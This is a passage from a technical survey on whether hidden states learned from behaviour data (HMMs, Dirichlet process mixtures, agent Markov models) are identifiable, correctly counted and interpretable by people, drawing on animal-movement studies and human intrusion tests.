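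Many different summaries can pass this test. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a patient, whose state could be anything from a set of symptoms to a complete molecular make-up. They compared their infinite POMDP with a model that has no hidden variables, in which the previous state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The infinite POMDP did better in all of their experiments, but they judged the models by how well they supported predictions and decisions, so the result is no evidence that its hidden states are more real.

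A state may predict an agent's moves without representing its purpose. The passenger's state 2 could be labelled "heading for E" or "the last terminus visited was A", because both are true at exactly the same steps and predict the same moves. The first label describes an aim and the second a fact about the past, but the algorithm does not distinguish between them.

Predictive states can still be meaningful. If an intention drives many of an agent's choices, a variable that tracks it will predict them very efficiently, so a good learner has some chance of finding it. But good predictions alone do not establish that the learned states match the process behind the behaviour, which was the aim of Unhelkar and Shah in 2019.

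### What theory guarantees for HMMs

Hidden states can sometimes be recovered. A model is identifiable if the exact probabilities of everything observable determine its parameters. Petrie proved that almost all HMMs with a finite set of outputs are identifiable up to renumbering of the states. About forty years later, Allman and colleagues gave a new proof that also clarifies why this result holds.

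Given the hidden state at one moment, the earlier outputs, the current output and the later outputs are independent of one another, so they serve as three separate measurements of that state. A theorem by Kruskal shows that three measurements determine the hidden classes uniquely, apart from renumbering, as long as the measurements differ enough from state to state. Two would not be enough, because a two-way table of probabilities can be split into hidden classes in many ways.

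The proof also shows how long a stretch of outputs the observer needs. For r hidden states and m possible outputs, the probabilities of 2k + 1 consecutive outputs are enough if

(k + m − 1 choose m − 1) ≥ r.

With five hidden states and three outputs, k = 2 is enough, since (4 choose 2) = 6. The observer then needs the probabilities of all sequences of five outputs, whereas earlier results required sequences of nine.

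The theorem assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of each of these 243 sequences, but real data provide only estimates. Allman and colleagues also assume that the number of hidden states is known, whereas a nonparametric method has to infer it. The theorem is therefore compatible with the example of Alice and the three-state Bob, whose models have different numbers of hidden states.

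The exceptions to "almost all" have zero volume in the space of possible parameters, so an HMM with randomly chosen parameters will practically never be one of them. But the parameters that describe human motives are not random. The proof excludes models in which two states have the same output probabilities, and going home and going to the dentist have the same ones because both require the train to E. Petrie's conditions also exclude the passenger, because they require every output to be possible in every state and the passenger never moves right in state 1.

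### Do the guarantees reach models with actions?

The closest results for models with actions come from economics. *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables* (Hu and Shum, 2008) considers an agent whose choices and circumstances are recorded, and a hidden variable that persists over time and may respond to both. This set-up is very close to that of the AMM. The journal version (Hu and Shum, 2012) shows that, under certain conditions, five consecutive periods of data are enough to identify the whole process, or four if its rules stay the same over time.

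The example of Harold Zurcher, a bus depot manager who decides each week whether to replace an engine, illustrates the conditions. The researcher sees his decision and the mileage since the last replacement, but not other factors such as road conditions. The conditions hold in a version of the model where the hidden variable affects how fast the mileage grows, but not in one where it affects only Zurcher's decision.

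In Hu and Shum's slides on the same result, the proof distinguishes hidden states by how each one changes the relationship between one period's observation and the next. If the hidden variable acts only through the decision, mileage follows the same rule in every hidden state, so the test cannot distinguish them. The AMM has this structure, so the guarantee does not cover it.

That doesn't make the AMM unidentifiable, since Hu and Shum's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An ordinary HMM is an AMM with one known state and latent transitions that don't depend on the action, and almost all HMMs are identifiable. Neither this result nor Hu and Shum's covers the general AMM.

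Even where the economic result applies, the numbering problem is more troublesome, because the method recovers discrete hidden states separately for each observed situation. State 1 at low mileage might be state 2 at high mileage. Hu and Shum match the states across situations with an extra assumption, for example by ordering them by the median of the next observation. Estimation can also be difficult even when the model is identified. In a simulation with 50,000 agents and two hidden states, their estimate of one transition probability averaged 0.136 with a standard error of 0.135. When they gave the estimator the hidden states, the standard error was 0.0075.

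### Why accuracy scores can mislead

Published scores can make the problem of finding what states mean look closer to solved than it is. To measure how well an algorithm has recovered known states, researchers first have to decide which learned state corresponds to which true one. This step is called state matching, and they usually choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest agreement. The Hungarian algorithm, also called the Munkres algorithm, finds this pairing without trying every possibility.

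Suppose a simulated passenger has three aims, and a model with three learned states divides 100 steps as follows.

| | True aim: reach A | True aim: reach E | True aim: meet a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned state 1 | 4 | 35 | 6 |
| Learned state 2 | 30 | 3 | 8 |
| Learned state 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The best pairing matches state 1 with reaching E, state 2 with reaching A and state 3 with meeting a friend. It is correct on 35 + 30 + 6 = 71 steps, so the researcher reports an accuracy of 71%. The other five pairings score 49%, 38%, 15%, 14% and 13%.

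An observer in the field has the learned states but not the true aims, and so cannot run this calculation. Picking one of the six pairings at random would score 33% on average, and the rest of the 71% depends on knowing the true aims. The 71% is the best score that any one-to-one naming of these states could achieve. It does not measure how well a person could name the states by reading the policies, though that person may do much better than chance.

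The overall figure also averages over large differences between the states. State 3 is named "meeting a friend", but that is the true aim in only 6 of its 14 steps. If the algorithm splits one true aim across several learned states, a one-to-one pairing must leave some of those states unmatched.

Matching also raises the score of a model that has learned nothing. If a program assigns one of two states to each step of an eight-step trace by tossing a coin, it will agree with the truth on half of the steps on average. After matching, the average rises to 64%, because the researcher may swap the two state numbers whenever that improves the score. The effect shrinks with longer traces, but an accuracy score on short ones needs to be compared with the score of random states matched the same way.

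A model can predict well and still score low. The two-state model that fits Alice's round trip scores 100% against her true states but only 50% against Bob's, even though it predicts every one of his moves.

Unhelkar and Shah compare the places where the latent state can change. This avoids having to match learned states to true ones, because renumbering the states does not change the list of places. The comparison still requires the true model, which is available in a simulation but not for a human commuter. To test names as well as groupings, a researcher could pair learned states with true ones on a few traces where the states are known, then score that pairing on the other traces. Another option is to ask people to name the states from their descriptions before seeing the answers.

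## Is the number of discovered states the number of real ones?

An expert who sees five states will probably look for five meanings, so the number of states needs checking before anyone names them. A Bayesian nonparametric model infers that number from the data, but the result may be higher than the real number. The prior can add small spurious states even when the rest of the model is correct, and slightly wrong assumptions can produce extra states whatever the prior.

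### One bell curve, several clusters

The main theorems concern mixture models, which are simpler than HMMs. In a mixture, each observation comes from one of several components, and the order of the observations doesn't matter. A Dirichlet process mixture uses stick-breaking to give weights to infinitely many components, so researchers instead count clusters, which are groups of observations that share a component.

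Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, study perhaps the easiest possible case. The data come from a single bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model fits bell curves with variance 1 and unknown means, so the right answer is one cluster. They set the concentration parameter, which plays the role of γ in the stick-breaking example, to 1. They proved first that the posterior probability of one cluster cannot settle above about 0.74, and then that it falls to zero as the amount of data grows.

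The cause is visible in the prior probabilities for 100 observations:

| Arrangement | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| all 100 in one cluster | 0.0100 |
| 99 in one cluster, 1 in another | 0.0101 |
| 98 and 2 | 0.0051 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.0002 |

Splitting off one of the 100 observations is slightly more probable than keeping them all together, because any of them could be the one split off. Accounting for the data does not correct this, because an observation in the tail of the curve fits better in a cluster of its own, one in the middle fits worse, and these effects average out over many observations. The two arrangements therefore stay about equally probable. Splitting off a pair is about half as probable as keeping a single cluster, splitting off three observations is about a third as probable, and so on. These relative probabilities add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit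 as observations are added, so the single cluster's share shrinks towards zero. It shrinks slowly, because the first 100 terms add up to only 5.2.

The expected number of clusters under the prior also grows with the data. With a concentration parameter of 1, it is 5.2 for 100 observations and 9.8 for 10,000. But Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, argue that the extra clusters come mainly from how the prior distributes cluster sizes. For any given number of clusters, it strongly favours very unequal sizes, so splitting off a single observation always remains fairly probable. They extend the result to data with any finite number of components and to many kinds of output, including discrete ones. In a simulation with four true components, a typical sample from the posterior had four large clusters and two tiny ones.

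Biologists have used Dirichlet process mixtures to count populations, for example in genetic data from 216 impalas, and officials may base conservation decisions on the results. Miller and Harrison regard this as a misuse of the model rather than a defect in it. These mixtures estimate the overall distribution of the data very well, because tiny extra clusters barely change it. A model can therefore predict well while giving the wrong number of clusters.

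### Can the count be repaired?

Miller and Harrison's theorems assume a fixed concentration parameter, but researchers usually give it a prior and learn it from the data. Miller and Harrison conjectured that the problem could persist even then. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022), Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues proved that learning the parameter can solve it. When the data come from a fixed number of components, the estimated parameter shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate, which makes new clusters less and less likely. A fixed parameter still gives the wrong number of clusters in the same setting.

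However, the main theorem requires components that all have the same shape, a limited range of values, and no overlap. The only result for bell curves concerns data in which every observation is identical. Real behaviours often overlap, since a resting animal and a feeding one can both move very little in an hour. The theorem shows that a prior on the concentration parameter can help recover the right number of states, but it doesn't guarantee this for data like these.

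Another option is a mixture of finite mixtures, which puts a prior on the number of components. The prior might give a probability of 0.5 to there being one component, 0.25 to there being two, and so on. The model draws a number from this prior, then draws weights for that many components. Nobile proved in 1994 that such a model finds the true number, provided it has the right family of component distributions and different mixtures produce different data. Miller and Harrison say this model is no harder to fit than a Dirichlet process mixture.

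In *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) prove that several versions of nonparametric mixtures that cap the number of components also fail to settle on the true number. Under suitable conditions, the total weight of the surplus components shrinks to zero, but some of them can still have a few observations.

Researchers can also fit the model first and merge surplus clusters afterwards. Guha and colleagues devised a procedure that does this for each posterior sample, and Alamichel and colleagues proved that it also gives the right number of clusters for a wider range of models. It is hard to decide how small or how similar clusters must be before merging them, because the threshold depends on how quickly the posterior approaches the truth, which differs between models. Deleting tiny clusters is easier, but it lacks such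 a proof and can remove a state that is real but rare, such as the intention of a passenger who goes to the dentist once a year.

The theorems describe what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, so they don't show how much the problem matters for ordinary data sets. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) examined this with simulations and gene expression data. Dirichlet process mixtures overestimated the number of clusters, but only to a limited degree, and a good method of choosing one representative clustering from the samples may correct this. Mixtures of finite mixtures often gave very similar results. Both kinds of model could overestimate considerably when the assumed component distributions were wrong.

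### What is known about hidden Markov models

None of these theorems automatically applies to an HMM. A mixture is the special case of an HMM in which the current state has no effect on the next, so similar problems are likely but harder to prove.

One reason is that an HMM can include a superfluous state in more ways. Suppose an agent really has only one state. A two-state HMM can reproduce its behaviour with two identical states, or with a second state that the agent almost never enters. In the latter case, the data barely constrain the second state, so the model can fit it to a few odd observations. Gassiat and Rousseau (2012), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models*, rule out such cases with a strong prior on the transition table. With k states and d output parameters per state, the prior for each row must carry as much weight as more than k(k − 1 + d) earlier transitions.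 For ten states with normally distributed outputs of unknown mean and variance, this means more than 110. Under this and some other conditions, their Bayesian estimator converges to the true number of states. To their knowledge, this was the first such result for HMMs.

A count of the states in use may still be wrong. In the special case of a two-state model and independent observations, Gassiat and Rousseau prove that a strong enough prior makes the extra state a copy of the real one. The model then uses both states, although one is enough.

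van Havre, Rousseau and colleagues (2016), in *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states*, instead look for priors that empty the extra states, so that the remaining ones can be counted. They prove that this works if each row's prior has some very large parameters and some very small ones. But when the true number is unknown, their formula for the same ten-state example requires each row's parameters to add up to more than 8,000. The prior then outweighs the data in all but very long traces, and it makes the rows almost identical, whereas an agent's goals usually persist from one step to the next. For samples of a few hundred observations, van Havre and colleagues found computational problems and turned to other priors.

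Both results concern HMMs with a fixed upper limit on the number of states, so they do not cover the HDP-HMM or the infinite AMM. In the HDP-HMM's worked examples, the prior on each row of the transition matrix counted as only four transitions. Van Havre and colleagues consider the HDP-HMM poorly suited to counting states because it creates redundant states and switches rapidly between states. The sticky parameter reduces these problems, but neither paper proves that it makes the count correct. The number of states in a fitted infinite AMM is therefore best treated as a working estimate.

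### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

A good prior on the number of states helps only if the rest of the model is about right. Models called mixtures of finite mixtures give the correct count when their assumptions hold. But if the true components have a different shape from the assumed ones, the estimated number of components generally grows without limit as data accumulate, according to a theorem by Cai and colleagues that Chaumeny and colleagues describe. For example, a model that allows only bell curves can approximate one lopsided curve with two of them, and more data justify adding a third and a fourth.

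The same thing happens in HMMs that researchers fit without any prior. To choose between models of different sizes, they usually take the one with the lowest score on an information criterion. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = −2 log L + p log T,

where L is the likelihood of the fitted model, p its number of parameters and T the number of observations. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a penalty of 2p instead of p log T, so it penalises extra states less.

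*Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) tested these criteria on simulated animal movements. At each observation, the animal had a 10% chance of switching between two states, one with short steps and one with long steps. In seven scenarios, the researchers added a feature that the fitted models ignored, but kept two states. They generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations for each scenario and fitted HMMs with two to five states. They also tested a third criterion, the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), which resembles BIC but favours states with clearly different outputs.

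| Feature that the fitted models ignored | BIC lowest for two states | ICL lowest for two states |
|---|---|---|
| none (correct model) | 100% | 100% |
| outliers in 0.5% of observations | 30% | 58% |
| more very long steps than assumed | 0% | 26% |
| switching depends on the time of day | 14% | 100% |
| individuals differ | 79% | 96% |
| time spent in a state follows a different distribution | 0% | 100% |
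| switching depends on the last two states | 2% | 92% |
| step lengths drift within a state | 5% | 100% |

AIC was worse. It pointed to two states in only 37% of runs with the correct model, and almost never in the other scenarios.

In the scenario with very long steps, the fitted models assumed that step lengths in each state follow a gamma distribution, a standard family of skewed curves. The true distribution for the long-step state had a heavier tail, but two gamma distributions together fit it well. An HMM can combine them by using two states for the same behaviour, so BIC selected three states in every run. Pohle and colleagues describe such extra states as mopping up structure that the model leaves out.

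More data make this worse. Going from two states to three in these models adds six parameters, so with 5,000 observations BIC selects the third state if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 26, or 0.005 per observation. With 50,000 observations the threshold falls to 0.00065 per observation. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the sample size, while the gain in log-likelihood from compensating for a flaw in the model grows in proportion to the sample size, so with enough data BIC will select an extra state for even a tiny flaw.

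ICL did much better in most scenarios, but it favours distinct states and so can miss real ones that overlap. In two further simulations with three overlapping states and a correct model, ICL selected two states in 64% and 62% of runs, while BIC selected three in at least 98%.

The AMM avoids some of these problems because its policy doesn't assume that actions follow a particular curve. Most of the others can still occur. For example, if an observer pools the traces of many passengers, an extra latent state might separate patient passengers from impatient ones instead of separating two destinations.

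Adding a feature missing from the model sometimes reduces the number of states selected. Li and Bolker (2017), in *Incorporating periodic variability in hidden Markov models for animal movement*, reanalysed hourly locations of four Florida panthers, roughly 10,000 to 15,000 per animal. Earlier researchers had found that BIC favoured as many as six states, but used three because six were hard to interpret. When Li and Bolker let the probabilities of switching between states vary with the time of day, BIC favoured fewer states, although still more than they considered easy to interpret.

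### Bringing in expert judgement

It is rarely practical to correct every flaw at once, because the model becomes too complex to fit reliably. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion can give sensible numbers of states in all applications. They propose a procedure that combines such criteria with expert knowledge:

1. Decide in advance which numbers of states are plausible, and fit those models.
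2. Inspect each model's states and the sequence of states it assigns to the data.
3. Check where each model fits badly.
4. Use the information criteria as a guide to how much each extra state improves the fit.
5. Choose a number in the light of these results, the purpose of the study and expert knowledge.
6. If several models remain reasonable, report them all.

They demonstrate it on 25,103 hourly locations of a female muskox in east Greenland. Biologists expected her to rest, feed and move around, so the researchers considered two to five states. The three-state model matched these expectations well. Its states were almost no movement, short steps with many turns (about 59 metres an hour on average) and longer, straighter steps (about 286 metres). The four-state model added long-distance travel, about 6% of the time. The researchers thought it unlikely that she was fleeing from something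 in that area. The five-state model had two nearly motionless states, with average steps of 3.4 and 10.8 metres. The collar's error was about 10 metres, so the difference between them could be measurement error.

AIC and BIC both favoured five states over fewer. When Pohle and colleagues tried larger models, with up to nine states, both criteria favoured nine. But the researchers concluded that either three or four states would be a reasonable choice.

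The collar's error is expert knowledge that anyone can check, so it gives a good reason to distrust the fifth state. The expert belief that muskoxen in the area rarely flee is a weaker reason to drop the fourth, because unusual behaviour is one of the things a discovery method might find. Pohle and colleagues accept that the choice is partly subjective and ask researchers to explain their reasons. They add that using a Bayesian prior to force a small number of states only shifts the problem to choosing the prior.

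### The oryx that recovered 79 times

A study of diseased antelopes shows how much can depend on such judgements. In 2016, conservationists began releasing scimitar-horned oryx, which had disappeared from the wild, in Chad. An outbreak of several diseases killed many of them in 2018. In *Detecting disease progression from animal movement using hidden Markov models* (2025), Kim, Michelot and colleagues tried to infer from collar data when each animal became infected. They had 111,158 locations from 84 oryx, 38 of which had died.

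The researchers compared models with three, four and five states. The three-state model was meant to separate healthy, infected and dead animals, but it could not distinguish larger movements from smaller ones. The four-state model divided the healthy state into exploring and resting. The five-state model also divided the infected state, and it produced infections that they considered implausibly long. They kept four states, citing Pohle and colleagues' advice to rely on knowledge of the subject.

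Choosing the number of states did not settle what they meant. When the four-state model allowed every transition except a return from death, the median oryx moved from healthy to infected 79 times and back again 79 times, often within a day. "Not moving" would have been a better label for the "infected" state, because its average step was only 4 metres an hour, less than the collar's error of about 10 metres.

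Kim and colleagues then ruled out recovery and allowed infection to begin only while an animal was resting. The model still had four states, but the average step in the infected state rose from 4 to 194 metres. The state now covered long periods of reduced movement, which is closer to what a sick animal might do. The restricted model correctly classified 33 of the 38 dead animals, more than restricted models with three or five states did.

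The researchers had good reason to reject the first version. Oryx do not recover from a serious infection several times a day, which was known independently of the model. The label was therefore wrong, but the state may still be useful. The evidence that the data favour such rapid switching is also weaker than it looks. The study's appendix gives a log-likelihood of about −825,583 for the unrestricted model and −819,190 for the restricted one, where higher is better. The unrestricted model includes the restricted one as a special case, so its best fit cannot be worse. If the two figures are comparable, the fitting procedure missed the unrestricted model's best solution, which might have switched less often.

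Ruling out recovery is a stronger assumption. Kim and colleagues cite recovery rates of about 65% in wildlife and 90% in livestock for two of the diseases involved, but defend the assumption by arguing that these oryx often had several infections at once, that nearly half of the study animals died, and that field staff saw only one recovery. They also tried a model with a separate recovered state, but could not use it to distinguish recovered animals from healthy ones, because no oryx went from long steps to short ones and back to long ones for extended periods. The assumption is reasonable for this outbreak, but because the model excludes recovery from the start, its results are not evidence that the animals did not recover.

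The figure of 33 out of 38 is partly a real test, because the researchers did not use the deaths to fit the model (versions that included them failed to converge). But they did use the same deaths to help choose the number of states, so the score may be somewhat optimistic. It also doesn't measure how many of the 46 survivors the model wrongly classified as infected or dead.

More importantly, it tests the label "dead", not the label "infected". A collar that stops moving is a fairly direct sign of death, while an animal may move less because it is ill, hot, injured or well fed. For one oryx that tested positive for five infections, the restricted model found an infection before death, but a related model with two time scales found a sudden death with no infection before it. Kim and colleagues could legitimately use their knowledge of the outbreak to discard impossible histories, but their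 preference for shorter infections comes closer to fitting the model to expectations, because the model was supposed to reveal how long infections last. Blood tests of animals that the model classified as healthy would have been a more direct check, but veterinarians sampled only ten oryx during the outbreak, and all ten tested positive.

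## Are the states that fit the data best the ones people understand?

Pohle and colleagues relied on their own sense of which states were meaningful when they passed over the best-fitting models of the muskox. In *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations*, Hoernle, Gal and colleagues (2019) measured that kind of judgement in an experiment with 240 people. They fitted one type of model with many settings and found that the settings with the best statistical scores did not produce the results people recognised most easily.

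### Dividing a museum game into periods

The data came from Connected Worlds, an ecology simulation at the New York Hall of Science. Water enters from a waterfall, and students move foam logs to steer it towards a desert, grasslands, a jungle or wetlands, where the trees they plant flourish or die. Many students act at once, so it is hard for them or their teacher to tell afterwards what caused what. The researchers wanted to divide each eight-minute session into periods of stable water flow that a teacher could then discuss with the class. They used only the water levels, recorded once a second, so the latent states describe how the simulated world responded to the whole group, not what any one student intended.

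The researchers used the sticky HDP-HMM, in which a larger κ makes each state more likely to continue. Ten of their twelve models had fixed values of κ between 1 and 700. With the α and β of the earlier worked example, a state lasts about three seconds at κ = 5, about half a minute at κ = 100, and nearly four minutes at κ = 700. The eleventh model, which they call fully Bayesian, learned κ from the data. The twelfth, a baseline, cut the sessions into periods of random length whose average matched that of the other models' periods.

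Participants judged the periods from images of the water flow, in one of two tests:

- In the odd-one-out test (Forward Simulation in the paper), they saw five images, four from one period and one from the period just before or after it, and picked the one that did not belong.
- In the matching test (Binary Forced Choice), they saw one image from near the boundary between two periods, along with four images from each period, and decided which period it came from.

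Hoernle and colleagues took the intruding image from a neighbouring period because the water flow changes over time, so an image from a distant period would be too easy to spot. This choice also makes the tests sensitive to exactly where a model places the boundaries between periods.

The participants were engineering undergraduates and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After a tutorial and a comprehension quiz, each answered 20 questions, with no more than two about any one model. The researchers chose 12 moments in each of two sessions and based the questions for all 12 models on them, so that no model was tested on an easier part of a session.

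### What fitted best and what people recognised

With only two sessions, the researchers could not set data aside to test predictions. They instead used two information criteria, DIC and WAIC, which estimate how well a fitted model would predict new data. κ = 5 scored best on both criteria, with κ = 1 and κ = 10 close behind. People did best with much larger values, κ = 200 in the odd-one-out test and κ = 100 in the matching test.

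The raw scores are hard to compare because guessing yields an average of 20% on the odd-one-out test and 50% on the matching test. The table therefore also shows each score rescaled so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

| Model | Odd-one-out: correct | Odd-one-out: adjusted for guessing | Matching: correct | Matching: adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed κ | 83% (κ = 200) | 79% | 82% (κ = 100) | 64% |
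| Fully Bayesian | 72% | 65% | 70% | 40% |
| Random periods | 53% | 41% | 53% | 6% |

Random periods score 53% in both tests, which is barely better than guessing in the matching test but far better in the odd-one-out test. This is probably because images taken close together in time look alike, wherever the boundaries are. A person can therefore often find the odd image even when the model has discovered nothing. In the matching test, the image comes from near the boundary, so an arbitrary boundary gives the participant almost no useful information. A high score in the matching test is therefore better evidence that a boundary marks a real change.

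Hoernle and colleagues also prefer the matching test, but for a different reason. They used regression to adjust the scores for differences between participants, sessions and question order. The adjusted matching scores peaked clearly at κ = 100 and κ = 150, while the odd-one-out scores varied too much to show a peak. The 83% for κ = 200 is therefore weak evidence that 200 is better than nearby values. But every model did better than the random baseline in both tests.

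They say the peak occurs because a low κ produces many short periods, some of which capture only noise, while a high κ produces long periods that combine too many activities to make sense. The extra short periods can still improve the fit, as redundant states did in Fox and colleagues' meeting recordings.

The main weakness is that all of these results come from sixteen minutes of play. The 240 participants gave about 4,800 answers, or 400 per model. If the two tests had equal numbers of participants, each accuracy figure comes from about 200 answers and has a standard error of about three percentage points. The differences between models were statistically significant, but adding participants would not show whether a third session would give the same result. The best value of κ also depends on the time step. If the museum had recorded the water ten times a second, a period of the same length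 would contain ten times as many steps, and the model would need a larger κ to favour periods of that length. The experiment shows that the states that fit the data best can differ from the ones people recognise best, but it does not provide a value of κ to use with other data.

### Coherent periods and correct labels

The participants did not have to name anything. An answer counted as correct if it matched the model's division of the session, so a high score means that people could see the model's grouping. That helps with labelling, because an expert is unlikely to find a good name for a period whose images have nothing in common. But people can see a grouping without knowing the correct label for it. If the passenger on the transit line moves right in four images and left in one, anyone can pick the odd one out without knowing whether the passenger is going home or to the dentist.

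The tests also do not check whether separate visits to the same state look alike. Labelling requires this because a state can return several times in a session, and its label applies to every visit. In the tests, all four images of a period came from one continuous stretch, and the intruder came from the stretch next to it. A model could therefore pass both tests while using state 2 for water flowing to the desert in the second minute and to the jungle in the seventh.

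The choice of judges also matters. Engineering students and online workers can say whether images look alike, but teachers and the students who played are the people who would use the periods. They might understand a period that looks incoherent to an outsider, such as one in which a group tried several ways of saving the same trees.

### The precedent in topic models

The idea for these tests came from research on topic models, which find themes in large collections of text. The algorithm outputs a topic, like a latent state, as a numbered table of probabilities, in this case for words. In 2009, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised two intrusion tests in *Reading Tea Leaves* to find out whether people see themes in these tables. In the word test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, and has to find the intruder. Apple, for example, is easy to spot among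 dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. In the topic test, the person sees the start of a document with four topics and picks the one that the model did not assign to it.

They fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight Mechanical Turk workers did each task. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted unseen documents best but did worst in the human tests. In the word test, models that predicted better tended to have topics that people found less coherent. For example, seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder in a topic whose own words included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis".

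Chang and colleagues note that the test may have disadvantaged the correlated model, because its intruders might come from a closely related topic and so be harder to spot. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) did find that people spotted the intruder slightly less often when it was closer in meaning to the topic's words. A fair comparison between models therefore needs intruders of similar difficulty. Hoernle and colleagues used the same moments for every model, but when a model's periods are short, neighbouring periods are still closer in time, and probably more alike, than when they are long. This could partly explain the low scores at small values of κ.

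Other researchers have questioned how much the 2009 results can support. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) calculated that eight workers per task are too few to compare models reliably, and used at least fifteen. In their study, one model did better in the word intrusion test and another when people rated the topics, so which model people understand best depends on how researchers test it. They also found that people unfamiliar with the source material can miss a sensible topic. One topic included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker", which summarise the *New York Times* property listings well, but only 23% of workers found the intruder, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Excluding answers from people who did not know the words substantially raised the scores of the model with the most specialised topics.

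This is some evidence that domain knowledge affects which groupings look coherent, but the measures still conflict when the judges know the subject. Prouteau and colleagues recruited philosophy students to judge topics from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. Top2Vec had the best automatic coherence scores but the lowest human accuracy in the word intrusion test, at 69%. It came first in a second test, in which students had to say whether a set of words came from one topic or from two similar ones. A model can therefore keep its groups distinct without each group having an obvious theme, and an expert who labels states needs both distinct groups and obvious themes.

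### From coherence to a name that works

Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProxAnn* that coherence is not enough to make a category valid, and they use a test closer to labelling. A person reads seven documents and the main words from a topic, names the topic, and then judges how well seven other documents fit the name. If these judgements agree with the model's assignments, the name also applies to documents that were not used to choose it. Crowd workers agreed with one another more on Wikipedia topics than on summaries of bills from the US Congress, which require more background knowledge. The study did not use experts and leaves their role as an open question. The same procedure would suit latent states, with stretches of behaviour in place of documents. It would also test recurrence if the stretches judged after naming came from separate visits to the state.

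The paper by Hoernle and colleagues has had little direct follow-up. Ben-Gurion University's page for it lists a single Scopus citation, and there seems to be no replication with human judges. The closest recent study is *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026), which divides recorded consultations into emotional phases. An ordinary HMM had a slightly higher likelihood than a sticky HDP-HMM but switched phase about four times as often. The sticky model's boundaries agreed better with those chosen by a language model acting as judge (0.302 against 0.266, where 1 is perfect agreement). This agrees in direction with the museum result, but the gap is small, both scores are low, and the study used a language model rather than a person as the judge.

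Language models could make intrusion tests much cheaper. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied an odd-one-out test to 56 features, which are patterns of activity inside a neural network that processes text. Human judges were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A language model's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. But the human judges were the researchers themselves, so the result may not hold for people less familiar with such features.

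A judge can pass this kind of test for the wrong reason, as a later study shows. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) gave a language model a similar test on features from a network that predicts protein structures. A simple rule that looked only at which amino acids were highlighted did slightly better than the language model. Of the 17 features that passed with the language model as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. They then checked written descriptions of those 17 features against biological databases. The descriptions were always right about the amino acid, but their claims about its biological context held up in only 11 of the 16 cases that could be tested. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders that share the surface cue, so that a judge has to recognise the context. For the passenger, this would mean comparing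 trips that all go right but have different purposes.

### Human judgement as a prior

If fit alone does not select the model people understand, researchers can make human judgement part of the selection. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, express this in Bayesian terms. They look for the model M that maximises

p(X|M) × p(M),

where p(X|M) measures how well the model accounts for the data X, and the prior p(M) is higher for models that people find easier to use. Instead of assuming that, say, small models are easier, they measure p(M) by timing people as they work out what the model would predict. Faster answers mean a higher prior.

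Every measurement requires a user study, so the procedure keeps the number of studies low:

1. Train a large and varied set of models, and keep those whose accuracy is above a threshold.
2. Test one of them with people and record their average response time.
3. Estimate the response times for the untested models from those of similar models, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
4. Test the model with the lowest plausible time, which is the estimate minus an allowance for uncertainty, and return to step 3.

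Lage and colleagues tried this with decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple tests. One set of trees predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each set, a small group of machine learning researchers answered eight questions about each of ten trees, which the procedure chose one after another. Response times fell over the ten rounds, by more than practice alone seemed to explain. For mushrooms, the procedure settled on trees with few nodes and short paths, and for incomes it settled on trees that used few features. A single rule such as "prefer the smallest tree" would have missed part of what made the trees easy to use.

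With only nine participants for mushrooms and seven for incomes, the differences were not statistically significant. An earlier pilot on Mechanical Turk had failed because response times varied too much between people. Two trees with different path lengths had average times of 31.6 and 30.9 seconds. A full run with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000. Lage and colleagues conclude that such studies should involve the people who will use the model, who are likely to be more patient and to know the task better.

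The same procedure could choose κ for a model of an agent, with the matching test in place of response times. Setting the threshold in step 1 would be difficult. In the museum data, the models that people preferred were not among those closest to the best statistical score, so a strict threshold would remove them before anyone saw them. A looser threshold would keep them, but someone would have to decide how much fit to give up. The prior also favours models that people find easy, whether or not they are true of the agent, so the procedure could choose a tidier model that leaves out a real but unfamiliar state.

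### When nobody can be asked

Hoernle and colleagues recommend the fully Bayesian model when human tests are too expensive, impractical or unethical. It needs no tuning by hand, came fifth of the eleven models on both information criteria, and did clearly better than random periods in both human tests. It was 11 or 12 percentage points behind the best fixed value of κ, but that comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers could identify the best of the ten values only by running the human tests. A fairer comparison is with κ = 5, the value someone without human judges would have chosen.

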